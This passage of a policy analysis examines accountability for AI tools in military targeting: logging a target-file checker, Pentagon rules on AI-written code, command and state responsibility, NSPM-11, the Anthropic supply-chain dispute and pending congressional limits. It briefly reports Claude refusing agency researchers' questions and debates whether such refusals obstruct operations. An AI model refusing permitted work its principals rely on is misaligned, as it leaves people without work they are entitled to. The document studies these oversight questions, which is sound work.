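| Data | Saved copies of the images and records, with the dates of the observations | Find out what the checker had and what it lacked |
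| Output | "Current", with the full report as it appeared on the screen | Compare the answer with the facts |
| People who saw it | A named reviewer, from 09:12 to 09:17, and the members of the validation board | Find the witnesses and learn how long they had |
| Decision | The reviewer sent the file to the board | Trace the file to the next person |
| Reason | "June image matches March image; no new entrance" | Distinguish a misreading from a failure to look |

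With the software version and the saved data, investigators can run the checker on the file again. A language model may answer differently each time, so they should repeat the run, perhaps 20 times. One wrong answer in 20 suggests chance, while 20 in 20 suggest a fault that will affect similar files. Just Security's *Investigating (Mis)conduct in War is Already Difficult* finds that AI may help investigators collect and preserve evidence but make it harder to assess. A log of everything a model read doesn't explain its answer, but investigators can partly explain it by removing one image or document at a time to see which one changes the result.

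Records can also prevent a second mistake. The checker handles about 6,000 files in 30 days. If it failed because one supplier mislabels the dates of its images, the headquarters can search the records for other files that used that supplier's images and put on hold any targets that nobody has attacked yet.

Reviewers should record their reason when they make the decision. After a strike on a clinic, an officer may sincerely remember doubts they didn't have at the time.

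An agent needs a longer record because its final answer leaves out the searches it made and the files it opened. Code.mil's *Fundamentals for Designing an AI-Augmented Tool Chain*, Pentagon guidance for software teams, recommends keeping each version of a prompt and logging prompts, model outputs and agents' actions.

### The Pentagon's rules for AI-written software

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September, applies some of these ideas to code. Developers remain fully accountable for code that AI generates or modifies. The code counts as "unverified input", so they must review and test it much as they would handwritten code. A person must approve any AI-generated change to a security- or safety-critical function. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software.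 In *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, Harper (2026) thinks the wording suggests that personnel could face consequences if things go wrong.

Suppose the checker's supplier uses an AI coding tool to speed up the part of the program that reads dates. The new code treats a record's export date as the observation date, so old evidence looks new. Under the instruction, investigators should be able to find out which model wrote the change and which datasets the developers tested it on.

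They can also question someone who approved the change, but only if it counted as safety-critical. The instruction leaves each part of the department to design its own risk-based review, and a review might not count code that reads dates as safety-critical because it looks routine. Before the supplier starts work, the headquarters should therefore list the functions that could contribute to a wrongful strike.

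The value of an approval also depends on the person giving it. GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer* reports that developers at a Navy weapons centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, reject about 70 percent of AI-generated code before it goes into use. That is good evidence that they are willing to refuse code, but it doesn't measure how many faults they miss.

These rules cover how developers build software and don't address how officers use its answers, but the idea of unverified input would also suit target files. If an analyst pasted a chatbot's sentence into a file, the sentence could carry the label "unverified" until a named officer had checked it against a source.

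### Three kinds of responsibility

After a wrongful strike, a force may need to determine who failed in their duties, whether anyone committed a crime, and what the state owes the victims, each of which requires different proof.

#### Administrative accountability

A commander can lose a post for keeping a faulty checker in use, even if nobody proves a crime. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Australian defence policy requires every AI-enabled function to have an identifiable Accountable Officer, who answers for its actions, decisions and results. Nobody can transfer that accountability to a technology. Officers must document each delegation of authority and each handover of accountability to another officer. The handover record is useful because staff move often, and the officer who approved the checker in March may have another job by June.

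#### Criminal liability

*Modes of Liability for AI Enabled Crimes* describes ways a person can be criminally responsible for a war crime, including committing it, helping someone else commit it, and failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime. The crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent, so a reviewer who honestly mistook a clinic for a warehouse would probably not be guilty of it.

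A commander can be guilty without sharing a subordinate's intent. Article 28 of the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, reproduced in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, holds commanders responsible if they "should have known" that forces under their effective control were committing crimes or about to, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures. The test for other superiors, such as civilian officials, is harder for prosecutors to meet. The University of Nottingham's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)* quotes that test: these superiors must have known, or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated", what their subordinates were doing. The United States does not belong to the court, but customary law also makes commanders liable for crimes they had reason to know about.

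Scharf and Bazzy write in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (2026) that commanders must seek out information reasonably available to them and must not rely unreasonably on subordinates' assurances. On this view, not knowing the checker's test results would be a weak defense for a commander who never asked for them.

However, Article 28 concerns crimes by a commander's forces. If everyone below the commander made an honest mistake, the commander may have had no crime to prevent. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that a fast system may also give no warning before it does harm. That lack of warning would be a better defense for a commander after the first bad strike than after the fourth, provided that someone had recorded the first three. Jenks and Roff (2022) argue that the standard will have to shift for AI-enabled systems, because it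 relies on commanders watching their subordinates for signs of trouble.

Scharf and Bazzy propose that courts treat AI systems as "digital subordinates", which commanders must test, monitor and correct. They would also treat developers and procurement officers as commanders. These duties are sensible, but treating a program as a subordinate is legally difficult. A program has no intent, so a court would still have to decide what crime it had committed. A developer at a software company also rarely has effective control over armed forces. Courts have yet to test these proposals. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, found no prosecutions for war crimes committed with autonomous weapons or other AI-enabled targeting systems.

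#### State responsibility

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, counts as the state's own. If an attack broke the law of war, the state must stop the violation and make reparation, whichever officer or program made the error. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* applies this to systems that attack long after someone has authorised them, because that person acted for the state. But if the staff took every feasible precaution and still made a mistake, the strike may have been lawful, and any payment to the victims would then be voluntary.

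### Does AI leave nobody to blame?

A "responsibility gap" exists when nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm. According to *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, Andreas Matthias first used the term for autonomous machines in 2004, and Robert Sparrow later applied it to weapons.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, and asks who is responsible. The programmers may have warned the buyer about the system's limits, and they can't predict everything a learning machine will do. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. The commander seems the most responsible, since an artillery officer who orders fire accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks it unfair to blame the commander, who did not control those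 choices. He concludes that using such a weapon would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

The checker is nowhere near that kind of machine, and Sparrow accepted that the artillery comparison fitted the weapons of his day. But he saw a version of the problem in advisory systems, such as one that wrongly labels an aircraft as hostile on a pilot's screen.

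The usual reply is that a person chose to use the system. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues against Sparrow that the commander had control because nothing would have happened if the commander hadn't activated the weapon. Wood (2024) argues that in almost all cases one or more people are plainly responsible for deploying the weapon and for what follows. *Principles into Practice* describes Deane Baker's comparison with a dog owner, who remains accountable if the dog unexpectedly attacks someone.

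This reply identifies someone who must answer for the harm, but how much blame that person deserves depends on what they could have known. In an article on The Cove, an Australian commander has 90 seconds to decide on a strike that an ally's model has recommended with a confidence of 0.94. Unlike dog owners, who usually know their dogs well, such commanders must answer for recommendations that they "neither built nor reviewed" and cannot fully audit.

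Commanders don't build their artillery shells either, but rely on engineers who have tested them and measured how far they tend to miss. The figure of 0.94 can't replace that testing, because the commander in the scenario doesn't know how often such recommendations have proved right. It would be fair to hold the official who approved the model responsible for its error rate, and the commander responsible for using it outside the conditions of its tests or ignoring a warning. If nobody had tested the model for this use, most of the blame would belong to whoever gave it to the commander, although the commander could still have refused the strike.

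The Cove's article proposes that the operator read out the recommendation, its confidence, the model's identifier and the origin of the data, and that the commander acknowledge each one. This would at least record what the commander heard. The legal officer would then ask five questions, including whether the staff can identify the target as lawful without relying on the AI. In the scenario the legal officer has 30 seconds for all five, so the staff would need to have done that work beforehand.

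Without such a division, blame tends to fall on the person nearest the accident. Bo cites aviation research in which pilots were still held responsible even as automated systems took over more of the flying. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that a gap in responsibility created by autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the existing gap for soldiers' honest mistakes. Bo agrees that the existing gap is real but does not accept it as inevitable, and doubts that anyone can compare the two without statistics on human error.

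Some cases presented as AI problems are mainly about human choices. Scharf and Bazzy describe an Israeli strike in late 2023 on Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander. An experimental AI tool estimated his location from intercepted calls, and someone approved the strike despite warnings within the military that it would destroy several apartment buildings. The strike killed more than 125 civilians. Scharf and Bazzy see it as an example of AI complicating accountability. But if the reports are right, the military knew about the danger to the apartment buildings. Investigators should ask why someone accepted that danger, just as they would if an informant had supplied the location.

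### One missed file, two investigations

Suppose a file describes a warehouse as an ammunition store, but the building is now a clinic. A new image shows a red crescent on the roof, and a local newspaper has reported the clinic's opening. The checker misclassifies the crescent as a shadow and can't access the newspaper because it isn't on the list of approved sources. It marks the file "current", the reviewer agrees, the board validates the target, and an aircraft destroys the clinic.

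In another headquarters, an analyst pastes the same file into a general-purpose assistant and asks, "Is this a valid target?" The assistant answers yes. The analyst writes "assessed as valid" in the file, the board approves the strike, and an aircraft carries it out.

| Point in the process | Questions after the checker's error | Questions after the assistant's error |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the tool | Director of operations: why did you accept this miss rate? | Analyst: who told you that you could use the assistant for this? |
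| Testing | Test team: did your files include buildings with new roof markings? | Nobody tested this task |
| Request | None: the software always asks whether the evidence is current | Analyst: what did you type, and what did you mean by "valid"? |
| Sources | Officer who approved the list: why did you leave out the local press? | Portal managers: could the assistant see anything beyond the file? |
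| Answer | Supplier: why did the software miss the crescent? | Supplier: did you ever claim that the model could assess targets? |
| Review | Reviewer: what did you see in the new image? | Next reader: did you know that this came from a chatbot? |
| Validation | Director, as chair of the board: did you know which sources nobody had searched? | Director: what evidence did you think supported "valid"? |

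If the portal saved the conversation, investigators could recover the exact question, the answer and the model version. But they would still have no approved task, definition of a correct answer or tested error rate to judge the answer by. The analyst would probably take most of the blame, even though the headquarters had allowed the practice to develop.

If everyone acted honestly, both investigations would probably end without a criminal conviction. The checker's records would give better grounds for administrative action, because they would show who left out the newspaper and who accepted the miss rate. The state's responsibility to the victims would not depend on which tool the staff used, but investigators could more easily establish whether the first headquarters had taken every feasible precaution.

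Recording accepted error rates can also discourage directors from measuring them. A director who accepts a 5 percent miss rate in writing has acknowledged that about 12 outdated files a month may get past the checker, while one who never measured the assistant has signed nothing. Anyone judging the two directors should treat the failure to test as the more serious fault, because otherwise commanders will learn not to ask for figures.

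Headquarters that don't use AI need these records too. Staff had reviewed the building at Minab several times, but no one had updated the database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

### What records cost

The checker's records would be valuable to an enemy. They list proposed targets and show what the force's satellites can detect and which disguises have fooled the software. The Department of War's instruction requires software to log errors without leaking sensitive information and treats design documents and code for military software as material to protect. A headquarters should store the decision records on the same secure network as the target files, prevent anyone from altering them, and log who reads them. But secrecy keeps evidence from courts, allies and victims' families, so a force should decide in advance which investigators may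 see the records.

Record-keeping also takes time away from review. The two reviewers have 1,200 minutes a day between them. If they spent five minutes writing an explanation for each of 200 files, they would have only 200 minutes left to examine them, or one minute per file. Instead, the software can save the answer that reviewers already enter before they see the checker's report. Reviewers could then write a full explanation only for the 17 or so flagged files, which would take about 85 minutes.

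Reviewers who expect an inquiry may write to protect themselves. If 200 records all contain the sentence "Evidence reviewed and found consistent", investigators learn almost nothing. Reviewers may also hold sound files, because an inquiry is more likely to follow a wrongful strike than a needless delay. Supervisors can reduce this by examining needless holds as well as bad releases. It also helps to separate the inquiry into causes from the one that considers punishment, as the US armed forces do after serious aircraft accidents.

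Another problem with narrow roles is that each person can truthfully say the failure lay elsewhere. After the strike on the clinic, the supplier could say that the checker met its standard, the testers could say that they followed the plan, and the reviewer could say that the newspaper wasn't part of the job. The board could say that it relied on a reviewed file. Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, whom Bo quotes, describe the same pattern in targeting generally, where civilians die and "everyone can persuade themselves, and others, that they are not to blame".

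A headquarters therefore needs one named officer who is responsible for how the roles fit together. In the example, this should be the director of operations, who can change the reviewers' duties and the checker's list of sources. Before the checker is put into use, the director should sign a list of the checks that nobody performs. If "local news about the site" had been on that list, the director would have had to assign the task to someone or explain why the headquarters could do without it.

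## Decide who may set, enforce and change the limits

The director of operations can change the checker's list of sources, but people outside the headquarters set other limits on the checker. The Pentagon issues policy, the supplier negotiates contract terms, engineers build restrictions into the software, and Congress can pass a law. The table shows how one limit, that the checker may never approve a target, would work in each of these forms.

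| Where the limit is | Who can change it | How quickly | What happens if an officer ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department policy | The official who issued it, or a superior | Days | The officer may face discipline, if anyone finds out |
| Contract | The Pentagon and the supplier together | Weeks or months | The supplier can object, sue or refuse to renew |
| Software | Whoever controls the settings | Minutes | The attempt fails, unless the software has a flaw |
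| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Months or years | Congress can investigate or withhold money |

Only the software can stop an officer at the moment of a mistake. It is also easier to change than a policy, contract or law, so one of those should establish who controls the software's settings.

### What NSPM-11 requires

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026 that ordered the update of Directive 3000.09, also sets policy for the Pentagon's AI contracts. It makes commanders, directors and agency heads "responsible and accountable" for not using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and for respecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties. The targeting manual is clearer about who is responsible for a wrongful strike.

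Nguyen and Horowitz read the accountability language more broadly in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz thinks the language would be a meaningful step if the administration took it seriously, but he questions whether anyone trusts this White House to do so. The memorandum names no reviewer outside the executive branch. It also creates no legally enforceable right, so a person harmed by an AI system could not sue under it.

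Agencies must also ensure that no company can prevent the use of a system that US forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This would protect the target-file checker from unannounced updates. But "the government" could mean an office in Washington, so the headquarters should have its own clause requiring the supplier to tell the director of operations before any update.

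The rule could also delay an urgent repair. Suppose the supplier discovers that the checker has started misreading dates, and approving the fix takes two ten-hour working days. At 20 files an hour, the faulty checker would process 400 files in that time. The supplier should therefore have to report serious faults at once, and the headquarters should be able to switch the checker off and review files by hand.

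It is less clear whether the rule forbids a model that refuses certain requests. A refusal could count as preventing use, although a buyer who knew about it beforehand could hardly call it sabotage. Testing for refusals before signing the contract would avoid most of that dispute.

Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The rule also covers subcontractors. One refusal would probably not be a pattern, but the memorandum doesn't define how many would. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements, which may settle how many refusals make a pattern.

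#### The framework it replaced

NSPM-11 rescinded a Biden administration memorandum and its associated guidance, including a 2024 framework for AI in national security. The framework banned some uses outright. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or political identity from biometric data alone. They could not remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. Before a strike, they could not rely on AI to estimate civilian casualties without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff.

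The framework also identified high-impact uses and set minimum practices for managing their risks, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) by the privacy group EPIC. EPIC objects that NSPM-11 contains no comparable framework. The memorandum did order a new governance policy and a classified annex within 90 days, so some of the old limits may have returned in documents that outsiders cannot read. Other laws and policies still apply, but commanders can no longer consult that list to see which uses are forbidden.

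### The Anthropic dispute

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 9 January 2026 Secretary Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, Liang reports. Anthropic would not give up two limits, one against using Claude for domestic mass surveillance and the other against using it in fully autonomous weapons.

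Negotiations failed, and in late February Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He issued the formal determination on 3 March. The designation lets the government keep a company's products out of its own systems and its contractors' government work. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

In August, a federal court in California rejected the designation under one of the laws, section 3252. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court also found the designation was unconstitutional retaliation against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

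On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The two courts could reach different results partly because of how the laws treat motive. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that section 3252 requires a bad motive by the company, and that the appeals court did not dispute that Anthropic had none. The majority held that the Act covers a risk whatever the company's intentions. The dissenting judge thought that both laws require malice.

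The majority asked only whether the Secretary's decision was reasonable. According to Steptoe, it relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, but the court considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

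Unless a higher court disagrees, the ruling therefore allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier because it reasonably fears that the supplier's AI will fail during an operation. The ruling doesn't establish that Anthropic's two limits were unwise, or that Claude ever failed during an operation.

In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that companies could otherwise be punished for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. The government opposed it on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court does not appear to have ruled on the request by early December, so the exclusion remains in force despite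 Anthropic's win in California.

The exclusion also affects other companies. If the supplier had built the checker on Claude, it would need another model, and the headquarters would have to retest the checker. NSPM-11 protects forces from a company that switches a system off, but here the Pentagon itself decided to remove the model. A headquarters should keep a second tested model ready, or at least a written plan for working without the checker.

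### What an agreement with another supplier may contain

The Pentagon has responded to criticism by pointing to its partnerships with Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to National Herald's *Pentagon's AI push faces caution from military leaders over battlefield use*. A company that accepts "any lawful use" can still announce that its agreement contains limits, so the exact wording matters, as the invented clauses below illustrate.

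| Clause | If the Pentagon loosens its policy on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|
| "The model will not direct autonomous weapons." | The limit stays until both parties change the contract |
| "The model will not direct autonomous weapons where policy requires human control." | The limit loosens too |
| "The model is not intended to direct autonomous weapons." | The Pentagon may argue that the clause never forbade anything |

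Readers should judge any limits that OpenAI or Google announces in the same way, and find out how the company would learn of a violation. On a classified network, a supplier may never see what users ask its model to do. Even the first clause would then depend on the Pentagon's honesty, unless the agreement let a company representative with the right clearance inspect the records.

### Who should decide

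A good reason for elected governments to decide what their armed forces do is that voters can remove a government but have no such power over a company's terms of use. A headquarters would also be hard to run if one supplier's model could help plan a strike, another's could not, and either company could change its terms during the campaign. The Pentagon told the court that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

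This argument is strongest when a force already depends on a system. It is weaker as a reason to punish a company that states its limits openly and declines a new contract, because the force can buy from someone else. Anthropic's case falls between these situations because it was negotiating new terms for a model already in use.

Suppliers may know about faults that a buyer hasn't found. If a company's tests show that its model confuses ambulances with army lorries, the company has good reason to refuse to sell it for choosing targets. The former officials add that penalties would discourage companies from having safeguards at all. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their warning that no company could keep its safety commitments "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation." The officials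 served under presidents of both parties, although the best-known signers, such as Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, worked for Democrats.

If an AI company warns that its model is unreliable, a buyer can check by testing the model. An objection to surveillance is a moral or political judgement, on which the company has no special expertise. The company may still refuse to take part, but its refusal doesn't settle what the government should be allowed to do.

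A standard of "any lawful use" is only as narrow as the law, which does not settle AI's place in the kill chain. The executive branch also decides what it considers lawful in daily practice, often in secret. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, writes that the Anthropic dispute left open whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress should draw the line, and he believes Congress should.

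A workable division of authority would let suppliers state tested limits and refuse a sale before anyone depends on the product. After the sale, only the government could change or stop the system, under rules that Congress had set for the most dangerous uses. This would not have fully satisfied Anthropic or the Pentagon, but each would have known before signing what the other could do.

### What Congress is considering

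The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027 would put the review of autonomous weapons into law and extend it to AI capabilities. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would essentially ban lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The draft would also ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. Anthropic wanted limits on both subjects.

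The two limits differ, though. Anthropic's would have kept Claude out of fully autonomous weapons, while the draft would allow such weapons if people had exercised enough judgement beforehand. The Small Wars Journal writes that a provision from Senator Mark Kelly would override a looser rewrite of Directive 3000.09 and keep humans in the kill chain. The first claim is reasonable, because a directive cannot override a statute. The second goes too far if the provision merely repeats the current directive, which doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

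The committee's draft largely follows a bill that Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill puts a weapon in Level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and in Level 2 if the risk would be moderate to high. A drone that jams radios over an empty desert might be Level 1, while one that carries explosives would be Level 2. These levels are easier to apply than "appropriate levels of human judgment" alone, but most weapons that matter would be in Level 2.

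The Senate Armed Services Committee also wants a central repository for incident reports. Liang says it would cover failures, near misses and unintended behaviour. If one headquarters found that its checker had misread dates, others using the same software could look for the fault before it harmed anyone. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that weapons work against enemies who adapt, but this year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

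Three senators also introduced separate bills in June. The committee's draft includes substantial parts of Kelly's bill on autonomous weapons, the U.S. Senate's *To establish requirements for human judgment in the use of force* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026), would require accountable individuals for each weapon system it covers. Gillibrand's bill, the U.S. Senate's *To provide for secure and accountable use of artificial intelligence* (2026), would have the Secretary designate "high-consequence" uses of AI. The table shows how much the wording would matter to the checker.

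| Bill | What it covers | Would it cover the target-file checker? |
|---|---|---|
| Coons and Reed | Autonomous weapons and other AI capabilities | Probably, but it defines its two levels only for weapons |
| Kelly | The use of force by autonomous weapons | No |
| Schiff | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to recommend or engage targets or courses of action | Probably not, because the checker is not part of a weapon and recommends no targets |
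| Gillibrand | Uses that the Secretary designates, including "intelligence support to lethal targeting" | Probably |

The House version would instruct the Pentagon to update its own directive and would specify less about the contents. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that House lawmakers want to extend the limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection. That could cover programs that rank targets, which Directive 3000.09 leaves out. An earlier draft from the House Armed Services Committee also proposed an AI incident reporting programme and a framework for deploying new models quickly.

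None of these proposals was law in early December. The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, but the Senate failed to open debate on its own version and has not returned to it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Staff from the two armed services committees are negotiating a compromise. On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, described a push to add limits on chip exports to China, which the negotiators must also settle.

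If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, the bills expire. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to lead the Senate committee, so much of the text would probably return next year. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep changing its policy without waiting for Congress.

Legislation is slow, which is also why only a few limits should be in statute. A ban on AI launching nuclear weapons should be hard to change, but the checker's 30-day limit for images of buildings should be easier to change because the right number depends on the theatre and on how often satellites pass over it.

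### How to change a limit

Every limit will eventually apply to a case that its drafters didn't foresee. Staff may quietly ignore the rule if there is no lawful way to make an exception, but if exceptions are too easy to get, the rule hardly restrains anyone.

The Department of Homeland Security's updated AI directive, in effect since September 2026, lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the bans on particular uses. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* quotes Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who objects that a waiver needs no independent review, notice to Congress or the public, or expiry date. A waiver must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, but this protects people only where another rule already forbids what the waiver would allow.

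NSPM-11 has stricter terms for exceptions to its contract rule. An agency may keep working for up to a year with a company it would otherwise have to drop, and the agency's head must report the exception in writing to two senior presidential assistants within 30 days. A headquarters needs a similar procedure for exceptions to limits on systems. Congress has started to address this for weapons. The Institute for Law & AI lists a policy on autonomous-weapons waivers among the provisions of the fiscal 2026 defence act.

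| | Homeland Security's AI directive | NSPM-11's contract rule | The checker's age limit for images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves an exception | Chief AI officer | The agency, under a process its head sets up | Director of operations |
| Who reviews it independently | Nobody, according to Bowman | The memorandum names nobody | The commander's lawyer |
| How long it lasts | No expiry date | Up to one year | Three days |
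| Who hears of it | No required notice to Congress or the public | Two presidential assistants, within 30 days | The joint force commander, the validation board and any allies taking part, the same day |

Suppose cloud has hidden a region from satellites for six weeks, and a component commander asks to use images up to 60 days old. The request should estimate how many outdated files the exception would send to the board. If 50 files have images between 31 and 60 days old, and 10 percent of those files are outdated (an invented rate), the board would receive about five outdated files. The director could exclude the 20 files on buildings in towns. At the same rate, about three of the remaining 30 would be outdated, and mistakes at those sites would probably endanger fewer civilians.

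The software should apply the exception only to those 30 files, mark each one with the age of its evidence, and restore the old limit after three days. The checker should then go back to holding the files for any targets not yet attacked. Ten exceptions in a row would leave an untested limit in force for a month, so after the second renewal the director should have to propose a permanent change, with new tests.

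Making a limit stricter should require less approval than loosening it. Any reviewer who sees the checker misread a date should be able to stop it immediately, and only the director should be able to restart it. The worst result of a needless stop is usually a few hours of checking files by hand.

The director can waive the headquarters' own rule, but not the legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. If a drone could fly under the cloud and photograph the 30 sites, the lawyer should advise against the exception.
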